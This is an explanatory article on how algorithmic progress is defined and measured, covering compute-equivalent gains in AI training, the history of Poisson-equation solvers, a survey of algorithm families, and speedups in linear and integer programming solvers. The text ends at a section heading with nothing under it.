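# Measuring algorithmic progress in AI: what counts as an improvement and how new algorithms come into use

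## What counts as an algorithmic improvement, and how it is measured

Algorithmic progress is improvement in the methods computers use to solve problems, rather than in the computers themselves. In artificial intelligence, the term usually refers to better methods for building a model, such as a new network design, a better training procedure, or a better choice of training data. Researchers mostly measure it by how much less computation a new method needs to get the same result as an old one.

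Cheaper hardware also lowers costs, so its effect has to be separated from that of better algorithms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) distinguishes hardware price performance (the number of operations a dollar buys) from algorithmic efficiency (the performance a developer gets out of each operation). Developers can also spend more. In practice all three change at once, so measuring the contribution of better algorithms requires holding hardware price performance and spending constant.

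### Compute, loss and scaling laws

Compute is the amount of calculation a task takes. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers. The totals are so large that people write them in powers of ten. For example, 1e21 FLOP means a 1 followed by 21 zeros.

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) in a text. Its predictions depend on its parameters, which are adjustable numbers. A large model has billions of them. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer runs the model over a huge body of text, compares its predictions with the tokens that follow, and repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. A common approximation for the compute this takes is C ≈ 6ND, where C is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), N is the number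 of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2e20 FLOP.

Loss measures the size of that error. It is the average, over all tokens, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better predictions. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and a perplexity of 8 means that the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have some loss, called the irreducible loss.

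Loss falls in a regular way as models and datasets grow, and a scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to this pattern. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from one that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here E is the irreducible loss, the term with N is the error from having a finite model, and the term with D is the error from having finite data. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, use the constants E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these, the model in the example above has a loss of about 2.58. Using ten times the parameters and ten times the text takes a hundred times the compute and lowers the loss to about 2.13. Because the effect of scale alone is predictable, researchers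 can estimate how much compute an old method would have needed to match a new one.

### The compute-equivalent gain

For a classic problem like sorting a list, computer scientists judge a method by how the computation it needs grows with the length of the list. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, explained that this does not work for neural networks because training produces approximate solutions and nobody has a clear measure of how difficult a task like recognising photographs is. AI researchers tend to report record scores and ignore the computation used to achieve them. Improvements in those scores are hard to compare, since a rise in accuracy from 94.99% to 99.99% is a much bigger achievement than a rise from 89% to 94%. Hernandez and Brown therefore fixed the score and tracked how much computation was needed to reach it.

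The compute-equivalent gain measures the size of an algorithmic improvement. If method A reaches some score with compute C, and method B reaches the same score with compute C/f, the gain of B over A is f.

In an invented example, one team reaches a certain score with 1e21 FLOP, and two years later another team reaches it with 2.5e20. The total gain is 4. At a constant rate, that is a factor of 2 per year, or a halving of the required compute every 12 months. The literature uses all three forms. In general, a gain of f over t years is f^(1/t) per year, with a halving time of t × ln 2 / ln f years.

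*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) introduced compute-equivalent gain as a common unit for techniques as different as giving a model a web browser and asking it to think step by step. The gain is C′/C, where C is the training compute of a model that uses the technique and C′ is the estimated compute that would reach the same score without it. Davidson and colleagues could often find only a lower bound. Toolformer, a model trained to use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on some tests of facts and arithmetic. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those tests was more than 20. More training tends to help with everything, while many of these techniques help in only one domain, so the tools aren't worth a twentyfold increase in training overall.

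Effective compute is actual training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain over a reference method. If the later team in the example used the full 1e21 FLOP, its effective compute would be 4e21, provided the gain of 4 still held at that scale. The comparison is with a hypothetical model that uses the old method with more compute, parameters and data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that", as Hernandez and Brown put it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that someone first has to choose a performance metric and a model to compare against, so effective compute has no absolute value.

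A gain of 4 can mean getting the old result with a quarter of the compute or getting a better result with the same compute, and a technique that achieves one may not achieve the other. Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, greatly reduces the compute needed to reach a level that somebody has already reached, but it does little to help a developer surpass that level with the same compute. Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues (2025) rely on effective compute in *GATE*, an economic model of AI automation, but concede that it does not distinguish between reducing the compute needed for old capabilities and gaining new ones.

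Forecasters still want an estimate of algorithmic progress because regulation can depend on it. Some proposed AI rules apply only to training runs above a fixed amount of compute. If methods improve by a factor of 4, a model that used to need 1e26 FLOP needs 2.5e25, so the threshold has to fall by the same factor to keep covering it. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers the end point of this trend, where a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model and regulation by compute is no longer feasible.

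The estimated growth rate of algorithmic efficiency also matters for predicting what happens when AI systems do AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates the return to research, under steady growth, as the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. A higher return makes it easier for AI systems that improve AI to set off a self-sustaining acceleration. Overestimating efficiency growth by a factor of two therefore doubles the estimated return.

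### Five choices behind every figure

Every such measurement requires choosing an older algorithm as the reference, how much effort to put into tuning it, a task and a score that both it and the new algorithm must reach, a resource to count, and a scale at which to compare the two algorithms. Different choices can give very different gains for what looks like the same improvement.

The measured rate of progress depends on the task. Anson Ho (2024), in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, notes that perplexity has fallen fairly steadily over the years, whereas context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once, grew slowly until about 2022 and then rose sharply. The rate also depends on the required score, or performance threshold. In Erdil and Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), the estimated halving time varies by about a factor of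 ten with the accuracy level. They get around this by fitting a statistical model to all levels at once, which requires much more data and assumes a particular scaling law.

Loss allows a fair comparison between language models only when it is measured on the same text, split into the same tokens. Patel and Han (2026) could not rely on it in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* because they wanted to compare training datasets. They instead used the combined score on ten fairly easy benchmarks and accepted noisier results.

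The resource measured is usually FLOP, which misses some improvements. FlashAttention, a way of arranging one step of a language model's calculations to suit the chip, saves time and energy without reducing the number of operations, so it doesn't register as an improvement in FLOP. Measuring in dollars captures such savings, along with many other changes. Hernandez and Brown found a tenfold reduction in the FLOP needed to reach one image-recognition target. Entrants in DAWNBench, a public contest, cut the dollar cost of reaching the same target by a factor of 184, from $2,323 to $12.60. The two figures cover different periods, but most of the gap presumably reflects cheaper chips, cheaper cloud services and better use of the chips' capacity.

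Measured improvement also depends on which models' compute is counted. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI (2026) gives the example of DistilBERT, a distilled version of the language model BERT that kept 97% of BERT's capabilities for 3% of the training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, without which DistilBERT could not exist. Some published figures also measure the cost of running a finished model rather than training it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, criticizes people for treating similar-looking training and running figures as if they confirmed each other.

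Some improvements yield larger gains when developers use more compute, so Gundlach and colleagues write the gain as a function of compute, f(C), rather than a single number. Suppose a new method saves a factor of 4 on small training runs and 16 on large ones. It would need 4 times less compute to match the old method's small model, and the old method would need 16 times more compute to match the new method's large model. Either comparison is a reasonable way to define the improvement.

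The same hypothetical method shows why the choice of reference algorithm matters. If a lab adopts it, never changes it again, and trains a larger model every year, the lab's gain over the old method climbs from 4 to 16 and perhaps further, but its gain over its own method of the year before is always 1, meaning no improvement. Gundlach and colleagues use real network designs to argue that a researcher can keep measuring rapid progress relative to an old baseline when there is none relative to current models.

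Measured improvements also depend on tuning, the choice of hyperparameters. These are settings that the developer picks before training, such as the learning rate (how far each step moves the parameters). A comparison can overstate or understate the new method's advantage, depending on which method is poorly tuned. Hernandez and Brown found that making the learning rate fall more smoothly often raised the measured efficiency of newer networks two- to fourfold, with no meaningful effect on their final accuracy. Stochastic gradient descent, an older procedure for adjusting parameters, long seemed inherently worse than its successor Adam for training Transformers, the network design behind most current language models. Later work found that the gap is very small with the right settings.

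Nobody can try every combination of settings, especially for large models. Patel and Han mainly tuned the peak learning rate, and they expect the true uncertainty in the gains they measured from model design to be larger than their error bars. Tuning is probably the hardest of these choices for an outsider to check, because published comparisons seldom make clear how thoroughly researchers tuned the method that did worse.

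### Why "algorithm" often includes data

In research on AI progress, "algorithm" can mean much more than a step-by-step procedure. Gundlach and colleagues, for example, count everything except compute as part of the "training algorithm". The term is this broad because researchers seldom observe the quality of an algorithm directly. Instead, as Cunningham and colleagues describe, they usually take the growth in capabilities, subtract what the growth in training compute would explain, and call the rest "algorithmic progress". Economists treat productivity in the same way, as the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital do not account for (the Solow residual). In AI, the remainder includes the effects of network design, training data and software engineering, along with any errors in the compute estimates.

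In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge says he thinks the term "algorithmic progress" is misleading. He compares Llama 2, whose training text was mostly random web pages, with the later Qwen3, whose developers trained it on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions to make it good at benchmarks. Llama 2 could probably answer more questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but no benchmark includes such questions. On this view, part of the measured gain comes from tailoring the training data to the benchmarks.

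Patel and Han tried to separate the effects of better data and better model recipes by training every combination of seven recipes and seven public datasets. In these small experiments, better data accounted for more of the gain than better recipes. They do not conclude that work on model design mattered little. Much of that work keeps very large training runs from breaking down. That lets developers use more compute but doesn't save any, so a measure of efficiency misses it.

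Epoch AI's page *AI software progress* now uses that term to cover algorithms, data quality and training techniques. Ho also prefers it, and says "algorithmic progress" is probably a bit of a misnomer. The older term is still common, and it usually has the same broad meaning unless a study has deliberately isolated the algorithm.

### Invention, demonstration and use

Discussions of progress also tend to conflate three events that can happen years apart. Someone invents a method and writes it down, someone shows in experiments that it beats the existing method at a scale that matters, and developers start using it routinely in working systems. The adoption lag is the time from when a method is first written down to its routine use.

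The most compute-intensive part of developing an algorithm can be demonstrating that it works. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued innovations that developers of leading open models had used and estimated the compute that went into developing them. Small experiments are an unreliable substitute for large ones. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that look good at small scale but fail at large scale. The reverse can also happen. Ho suggests that training a model to reason at length would plausibly have been a waste of time with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, though it became very important for much larger models. Such an idea can be published but remain unproven until someone has enough compute to find out that it works.

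Different methods of measurement detect different events. A mathematical proof that a procedure needs fewer steps establishes a gain when the procedure is invented, before anyone has run it. A controlled experiment shows what a method could save anyone who adopts it, even if nobody has. An observational estimate uses records of models that developers have already built, so it captures only methods in use and dates them by when the models came out. Ho concedes that one of his own estimates of this type implicitly assumed that all labs had equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. A stream of new inventions or the slow spread of a few old ones from lab to lab could produce much the same smooth decline in required compute.

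## Numerical analysis: Poisson's equation and the growth of cost with problem size

Numerical analysis is the study of methods for solving mathematical problems approximately, using arithmetic. One of the first well-known comparisons between progress in algorithms and progress in computers came from this field and was based on a single problem, Poisson's equation.

### From n^7 operations to n^3

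Poisson's equation relates a quantity that varies through space, u, to its sources, f. If f is the density of electric charge, for instance, u is the electrostatic potential. To solve it on a computer, programmers divide a cube into n × n × n cells and look for one value of u per cell. The equation then becomes the condition that six times each cell's value, minus the sum of its six neighbours' values, equals a known number. This gives n^3 linear equations with n^3 unknowns, or 262,144 of each when n is 64. They are difficult to solve because each cell's value depends, through its neighbours, on every other cell's.

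Keyes (2008), in *Scientific Discovery through Advanced Computing*, lists four methods, with the storage and number of operations each needs. The formulas ignore constant factors. The last two columns give the operation counts calculated from these formulas for a small and a larger grid, with logarithms to base 2.

| Year | Method | Numbers stored | Operations | n = 8 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
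| 1947 | Banded Gaussian elimination | n^5 | n^7 | 2.1 million | 4.4 trillion |
| 1950 | Successive over-relaxation | n^3 | n^4 log n | 12,000 | 100 million |
| 1971 | Conjugate gradients | n^3 | n^3.5 log n | 4,300 | 13 million |
| 1984 | Full multigrid | n^3 | n^3 | 512 | 262,000 |

Gaussian elimination subtracts multiples of one equation from others to remove the unknowns one at a time, as in school algebra. If the programmer numbers the cells row by row and layer by layer, the numbers of neighbouring cells differ by at most n^2, so all the nonzero coefficients lie in a band about n^2 wide. Removing one unknown changes about n^2 × n^2 coefficients, and there are n^3 unknowns, so the work grows as n^7. Elimination also fills the band with nonzero numbers, so at n = 64 the computer must store about a billion of them to find 262,144 values.

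Successive over-relaxation starts from a guess and sweeps through the grid, moving each value a little past the value calculated from its neighbours. Without this overshoot, the method is Gauss-Seidel relaxation, which dates from the nineteenth century and takes on the order of n^2 sweeps on this problem. With the best overshoot, about n sweeps are enough. Each sweep takes about n^3 operations, and the factor of log n accounts for the extra sweeps needed to match the greater accuracy of a finer grid.

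The conjugate gradient method also improves a guess, but it chooses the direction of each correction so as not to undo earlier ones, and it has no overshoot to tune. Bueler (2017) shows that the number of iterations grows in proportion to n in three dimensions, so the total work grows as n^4. The table's n^3.5 log n is presumably for the method with preconditioning, which first converts the equations into an equivalent set that is easier to solve.

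Multigrid builds on a weakness of relaxation. As Rüde (2025), in *Efficient Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*, explains, sweeps quickly remove errors that vary sharply from cell to cell but are slow to remove smooth ones. On a coarser grid, with half as many cells in each direction, a smooth error looks more jagged and sweeps can remove it. A multigrid cycle therefore goes as follows:

1. Sweep a few times on the fine grid and calculate how far each equation still is from holding.
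2. Transfer those discrepancies to the coarser grid and find a correction there by the same procedure, going down to ever coarser grids.
3. Interpolate the correction back to the fine grid, add it, and sweep again.

Each coarser grid has an eighth as many cells, so one pass over all the grids takes only 1 + 1/8 + 1/64 + ... = 8/7 as much work as a pass over the finest. Full multigrid first solves the problem on the coarsest grid, then uses each solution as the starting guess for the next finer grid. For many problems one cycle per grid is then enough, and the total work is of order n^3. No method can have a lower order, since just writing out the answer takes n^3 steps.

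The speedup from the first row of the table to the last is n^7/n^3 = n^4. At n = 8 this is 4,096. At n = 64 it is about 16.8 million, enough to reduce a six-month computation to about one second, and at n = 1,000 it is a trillion. The speedup therefore depends on the size of the problem, as it does for some improvements to neural networks, but here the formula gives it for any size without an experiment.

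### The comparison with Moore's law

US science agencies used this series of methods to argue that algorithms deserved funding alongside machines. The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Grand Challenges*, a supplement to the president's budget for fiscal year 1992, put the gain over 20 years at 3,000-fold from better methods and 1,000-fold from supercomputer hardware. Keyes (2012) credits the supplement with first popularizing the comparison. The Department of Energy's 2003 report *A Science-Based Case for Large-Scale Simulation* extended the comparison to four decades and described the two gains as comparable, at more than a million each. In Keyes's 2008 version, the two gains are equal. The table covers about 36 years, or 24 doublings if transistor density doubles every 18 months, and 2^24 is about 16.8 million, exactly the saving from the algorithms.

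The algorithmic and hardware gains match only when the grid has 64 cells on a side, because n^4 equals 2^24 only when n is 64. With 32 cells on a side, the gain from algorithms is a factor of about 1 million, and with 128 it is about 268 million, while the hardware factor stays the same. A caption in the 2003 report does state that algorithms matter more on larger problems.

The dates and hardware figures are also imprecise. Gordon Moore stated his law about the density of transistors on a chip in 1965, and there were no chips in 1947. *Research and Education in Computational Science and Engineering* (2016) dates optimal multigrid to 1974 instead of 1984 but keeps the 24 doublings, although the 27 years from 1947 to 1974 allow only 18, a factor of about 262,000. The 1992 supplement, by contrast, understates the hardware gain. Doubling every 18 months for 20 years would give a gain of about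 10,000, which would have put hardware ahead of the algorithms.

I would worry more about the starting point.

Banded elimination was a weak method for this problem even in 1947, because Gauss-Seidel relaxation already needed only about n^5 log n operations. Measured from Gauss-Seidel, the gain at n = 64 is a factor of about 25,000. The table also leaves out the fast Fourier transform, which rewrites f as a sum of waves, so that solving the equation takes one division per wave. According to *PittPack* (2019), Roger Hockney was the first to apply it to Poisson's equation, and he published the method, which takes about n^3 log n operations, in 1965. At n = 64, full multigrid needs 48 times fewer operations than conjugate gradients but only 6 times fewer than the Fourier method.

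The rough equality between the gains from algorithms and hardware therefore depends mostly on the chosen grid, dates and reference algorithm. On a large enough grid, the gain from algorithms still exceeds any fixed gain from hardware. The two also reinforce each other, because more memory lets users work on larger grids, where the better algorithm saves more computation.

### A survey of 113 problems

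Poisson's equation may also be an unusually favourable example. In 2010 a council of US presidential advisers wrote that gains from algorithms had vastly exceeded gains from processor speed "in many areas", but their data came from one area. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, examined how typical such gains are.

They looked at courses in 20 leading computer science programmes, picked 11 subfields, and took one textbook per subfield for each decade since the 1960s, where one existed, for a total of 57. They grouped algorithms that solve the same problem into families, such as the 18 methods of sorting by comparison, and kept a family if a textbook treated it as important and at least one research paper addressed it. They assembled 113 families from these books and more than 1,137 papers. They included only exact algorithms, which ruled out neural networks and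 most other methods in machine learning.

Sherry and Thompson counted an algorithm as an improvement if it reduced the order of growth of the worst-case number of operations. For a problem of size n, the gain is the number of operations the old algorithm needs divided by the number the new one needs, converted to a constant yearly rate. For the Poisson table from 1947 to 1984, that comes to 57% a year at n = 64 and 25% at n = 8. They compared the rates with the growth of chip performance on SPECInt, a standard set of test programs.

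| Problem size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

Rates of improvement varied widely around the median. Just under half of the algorithm families improved little or not at all, even on large problems. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, typically because someone replaced an exponential-time algorithm with a polynomial-time one. Hardware improved smoothly, while a typical family had one or two large jumps and long periods without any.

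The survey is much better evidence about algorithms in general than the Poisson table is, but its percentages are shares of textbook problem families, and each family counts once however much computing time is spent on it. Some families showed no progress because their early algorithms were already optimal.

### What the order of growth leaves out

Computer scientists write O(n^2) when the number of operations an algorithm needs stays below some constant times n^2 once the problem size n is large enough. This asymptotic complexity doesn't depend on the machine, so researchers can use it to compare algorithms from different decades, but it leaves out the constant.

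The constants for Poisson's equation can be estimated. Banded elimination takes about 2n^7 operations, according to *Summary of Notes on Nested Dissection Orderings*, a set of course notes. Achi Brandt, who developed much of multigrid, wrote in *Multigrid Methods in Lattice Field Computations* that multigrid should take less than 10 times the work of one multiplication by the matrix of coefficients. With seven coefficients per equation, that multiplication takes 13 operations per cell, so multigrid needs up to 130n^3. The gain at n = 64 could then be as low as 260,000 rather than 16.8 million, a difference of about six of the 24 doublings. Rüde argues that the constant is the critical quantity once the best methods all take a number of operations nearly proportional to the number of unknowns.

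Sherry and Thompson checked whether constants distort their results by calculating the number of steps, constants included, for the first and last algorithms in 65% of families. The improvements were nearly identical to the asymptotic ones. They caution that complicated algorithms may have larger constants and that researchers may be less likely to have counted them.

Counting operations also ignores the time a computer spends moving data. Multigrid does so little arithmetic that memory speed often limits how fast it runs, as *Geometric multigrid method for solving Poisson's equation on octree grids with irregular boundaries* (2022) points out. The course notes give the example of nested dissection, which reorders the equations so that elimination takes fewer operations. On a two-dimensional grid, it requires fewer operations than the alternative once the grid is larger than 10 × 10. But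 its irregular memory access could raise its relative running time by a factor of 2 to 10, moving the break-even point to somewhere between 20 × 20 and 100 × 100. Running old and new programs on the same machine, as researchers have done with solvers in operations research, captures such effects.

Worst-case analysis can also be misleading about ordinary use. Quicksort, a common sorting method, takes on the order of n^2 steps on the worst lists of n items but n log n on typical ones. In Sherry and Thompson's survey, a change that helps only on typical inputs would not count as an improvement. They chose the worst case because it requires no assumptions about which inputs are typical and because papers report it most often.

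The Poisson table holds the grid fixed, but users want a certain accuracy, which a better approximation within each cell can achieve with far fewer cells. In *FFT, FMM, or Multigrid?*, Gholami, Malhotra and colleagues (2014) timed five programs on two supercomputers, with up to 600 billion unknowns. For highly accurate solutions, the simple seven-point scheme on a uniform grid, the kind the table assumes, was at least 1,000 times slower than more refined schemes. The Fourier method was best when f was smooth, but multigrid was considerably faster when f had sharp local features. These results apply to smooth solutions on a cube.

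Fast matrix multiplication shows that an algorithm can be much faster in theory and still go unused. The ordinary way to multiply two N × N matrices takes about N^3 multiplications. It amounts to cutting each matrix into four blocks and multiplying eight pairs of blocks. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to use only seven block multiplications, with some extra additions. Applying his method repeatedly, to blocks within blocks, lowers the exponent from 3 to about 2.81. In 1990 Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd published a far more complicated method with an exponent of about 2.376. The constant factors in the running times of that algorithm and its successors are so large that Sherry and Thompson knew of no implementation of any of them.

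Suppose the constant were a million times larger than for ordinary multiplication. The new method would need less computation only once N^0.624 exceeded a million, at an N of about 4 billion. Each matrix would then have more than 10^19 entries, too many for any computer's memory. At N = 10,000 the method would be slower, yet comparing growth rates alone would suggest a gain of more than 300-fold. A better exponent guarantees less computation only above some problem size, which may be larger than anyone ever needs.

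### How conjugate gradients and multigrid came into use

Magnus Hestenes and Eduard Stiefel developed the conjugate gradient method in the early 1950s. *Some History of the Conjugate Gradient and Lanczos Algorithms* (Golub and O'Leary, 1989) reports that it came into wide use only in the mid-1970s. Adoption therefore took more than 20 years, and the table's date of 1971 refers to the method's revival.

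Part of the reason was that researchers misunderstood what the method was good for. With perfect arithmetic it reaches the exact solution in at most as many steps as there are unknowns, so they judged it as a rival to elimination. Rounding errors break that guarantee. According to a history from NIST, the US standards institute, naive implementations failed on some of the larger problems people attempted in the 1960s, and interest faded. John Reid then showed that on large systems with few unknowns per equation, the method could produce a good approximation early. In 1977 Meijerink and van der Vorst added a preconditioner, incomplete Cholesky factorization, building on an idea whose roots were already in the original paper. *Iterative methods for linear systems of equations* (2019) recounts how the combination became the standard iterative solver for a broad class of problems.

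Multigrid's lag is harder to date. Radii Fedorenko described an early form in the Soviet Union in the 1960s, and Brandt developed it into a practical general approach in the 1970s. The original form needs a hierarchy of grids, which is hard to construct for irregular shapes. Algebraic multigrid builds its coarser levels from the matrix of coefficients, so people can use it through a library without knowing how it works. The algebraic program that Gholami and colleagues tested was significantly slower than the specialized ones on a cube, but it was the only one that could be applied directly to general shapes and complex coefficients.

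Keyes describes how such libraries reached physicists through a US Department of Energy programme that paid specialists to write reusable solvers. Two programs for simulating fusion plasmas, M3D and NIMROD, each spent more than 90% of their running time solving linear systems. A solver takes a matrix and a right-hand side and returns the solution, so the teams could replace it without rewriting the physics code. M3D switched to algebraic multigrid from a library called hypre and ran about five times faster. NIMROD, whose equations were less like Poisson's, went from an iterative method back to direct elimination, using a modern parallel library called SuperLU, and its three-dimensional production runs also became about five times faster.

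By 2014 Intel's and NVIDIA's mathematical libraries included Poisson solvers, as did general packages such as PETSc and MATLAB. Multigrid also spread beyond science to animation. Researchers working with Disney's animators adapted multilevel methods from engineering to simulate a character's clothing, with 371,000 grid points, six to eight times faster than before. This speedup is far smaller than the factor of millions in the Poisson comparison, largely because the solvers being replaced were already much better than banded elimination.

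## Operations research: linear and integer programming solvers

Operations research applies mathematics to planning problems, such as scheduling aircraft or deciding what a factory should make. Planners usually state the problem as a linear or integer program and give it to general-purpose software called a solver. The main solvers are commercial products with numbered releases, so researchers can run releases from different decades on one computer and compare their speeds.

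### Linear and mixed-integer programs

A linear program is a problem of finding values for some variables that make a weighted sum of them as large or as small as possible, subject to limits on other weighted sums. Suppose a factory makes x machines and y tonnes of lubricant, for a profit of x + 2y. Capacity limits production to x + y ≤ 5, and demand limits lubricant to y ≤ x + 2. The best plan is x = 1.5 and y = 3.5, for a profit of 8.5.

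If x is a number of machines, it has to be a whole number, and the problem becomes a mixed-integer program (MIP). The best plan is then x = 2 and y = 3, for a profit of 8. Rounding x in the first answer doesn't work, because neither x = 1 nor x = 2 allows y = 3.5. In practice, whole-number variables often represent yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to open a warehouse, and 50 such decisions allow about 10^15 combinations.

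For linear programs, solvers use the simplex method, which George Dantzig proposed in 1947, or barrier methods, which developers built after a 1984 paper by Narendra Karmarkar. For MIPs, they use branch and bound:

1. Ignore the whole-number requirement and solve the linear program. In the example, this shows that no plan can earn more than 8.5.
2. Pick a variable that should be whole but isn't, and split the problem in two, here into x ≤ 1 and x ≥ 2.
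3. Solve the linear program for each branch. Drop any branch that cannot beat the best whole-number plan found so far, and split the others again.

Here the two branches give profits of 7 and 8, and x is a whole number in both, so the search ends. Harder problems can take hundreds of thousands of branches.

Linear programming shows why running times are worth measuring. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that the ellipsoid method solves any linear program in polynomial time, a guarantee the simplex method lacks. A survey of worst-case operation counts would therefore have recorded the ellipsoid method as the improvement. But according to *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023), no implementation of the ellipsoid method has performed satisfactorily, and much better results came from new versions of the dual simplex method, a variant of Dantzig's original algorithm.

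### Replaying old versions on one machine

The best-known measurements are by Robert Bixby, who co-founded the companies behind two leading solvers, CPLEX and Gurobi. His *Solving Real-World Linear Programs* (2002) concluded that better algorithms and faster machines had each sped up linear programming about a thousandfold in little more than a decade. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) summarizes his results and notes that they depended heavily on model size. Between 1997 and 2001, the average speedup over 677 linear programs was only 2.3-fold, but more than 20-fold for models with over 500,000 constraints.

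*A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) gives updated estimates of the speedups from 1988 to 2004, at 3,300-fold from algorithms and 1,600-fold from machines. For each model, Bixby counted the fastest of three algorithms. Which one was fastest changed over time, and the original simplex method now rarely is.

For MIPs, Bixby ran a much larger test in 2007. He recompiled twelve releases of CPLEX, from version 1.2 (1991) to version 11 (2007), for a bank of identical machines. He gave each release up to 30,000 seconds (about eight hours) to solve each of 1,892 models, which he had selected from a library of real business and academic problems. He compared each release with the next on the models that at least one of the two had solved, then multiplied the eleven average speedups together to get a total speedup of more than 29,000-fold with hardware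 held fixed.

Two releases brought especially large speedups. Version 3.0 was nearly 5.5 times faster than its predecessor because its dual simplex method had matured, and version 6.5 was more than 10 times faster, mostly because it implemented ideas from decades of published research.

Gurobi's first release, in 2009, performed about as well as CPLEX 11, so Bixby continued the series with Gurobi. In 2012 he reported a further 16.2-fold speedup from that release to Gurobi 5.0. The slides for his later talk, *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), show only a 9.3-fold speedup for the same releases, presumably because the test models had changed. The slides give a total speedup since 1991 of about 1.3 million-fold. Hernandez and Brown caution that Bixby, as head of Gurobi, had an incentive to show large gains.

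### The 43-million-fold speedup

In December 2010 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology published *Designing a Digital Future*, a review of US government spending on computing research. It included an example from Martin Grötschel, an optimization researcher in Berlin. A production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about one minute in 2003, which is about 43 million times faster. The council attributed a factor of 1,000 to faster processors and a factor of 43,000 to better algorithms.

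These numbers evidently come from an experiment that Bixby describes in his slides. The problem was a linear program with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. The 1988 version of CPLEX, which he started in November 2002 on a 2.0 GHz Pentium 4, took 29.8 days to solve it. The 1997 version took 1.5 hours and the 2003 version 59.1 seconds, for a software gain of about 43,500. The figure of 82 years is calculated by multiplying the 29.8 days by 1,000, a round number for how much slower a computer from 1988 was.

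A single problem can show that a gain of this size is possible, but it is weak evidence of the usual gain. Bixby's average gain for linear programs over about the same period was a factor of 3,300, one-thirteenth as much. The measured gain depends heavily on the problem chosen. Koch and colleagues list nine MIPs that they solved with old software on an old computer and new software on a new one, and the speedups range from 33 to 43,725. Luck also plays a part, since merely reordering the constraints can greatly change how long a solver takes on some problems.

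The council called the problem "just one example", as an answer on the question-and-answer page *Does progress in algorithms beat progress in hardware* points out. A post by brianpeiris in *Algorithms Rule Performance*, on a site for programmers, includes the passage without that qualification.

### Averages, time limits and unsolved problems

To average speedups across many problems, researchers in this field normally use the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n speedups. For speedups of 2 and 32 it is 8, whereas the ordinary average is 17. The geometric mean keeps one speedup of 43,000 from dominating the result.

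It doesn't settle what to do when the old solver runs out of time. Take three invented problems:

| Problem | Old solver | New solver | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 s | 10 s | 2 |
| B | 3,200 s | 100 s | 32 |
| C | Not solved | 36 s | Unknown |

The average speedup depends on how the researcher treats problem C:

| Treatment of C | Speedup on C | Average of all problems counted |
|---|---|---|
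| Leave it out | None | 8 |
| Stop after 1 hour and count 1 hour | 100 | 19 |
| Stop after 1 hour and count 10 hours as a penalty | 1,000 | 40 |
| Stop after 24 hours and count 24 hours | 2,400 | 54 |

The solvers are the same in every row. Koch and colleagues found the same effect in real data from MIPLIB 2017, a public library of MIPs. Counting each timeout as the full time limit gave a speedup of 37 with a one-hour limit and 335 with a 24-hour limit. Counting each timeout as 100 times the 24-hour limit raised the speedup to 8,125.

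Multiplying release-to-release averages, as Bixby did, can inflate the result further. Suppose a middle release made all the gains on A and B, and the newest release then solved C. With a one-hour limit, the first step averages 8, because it leaves out C, which neither release solved. The second step averages 4.6 over all three problems. The product is 37, whereas comparing the oldest release directly with the newest gives 19.

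This probably explains a large discrepancy in the CPLEX data. Koch and colleagues report that Andrea Lodi compared versions 1.2 and 11.0 directly on 1,734 MIPs and found an average 67.9-fold speedup. Bixby's chain of comparisons gives a 29,000-fold speedup for the same two versions. If every comparison in the chain had used the same problems, the times of the intermediate versions would have cancelled out, and the chain would have matched the direct comparison.

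Lodi's figure is almost certainly too low. On a slightly larger set of problems, version 1.2 solved only 15% within 30,000 seconds, against 67% for version 11.0, so most of version 1.2's recorded times are shorter than the times it needed. Bixby's method leaves out a problem until some release solves it, which amounts to assuming that earlier releases had been improving on that problem at the average rate. Hernandez and Brown considered his estimate conservative because time limits make old solvers look faster than they were, but they did not allow for this bias in the opposite direction. The true average could lie anywhere in a very wide range.

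### Progress from 2001 to 2020

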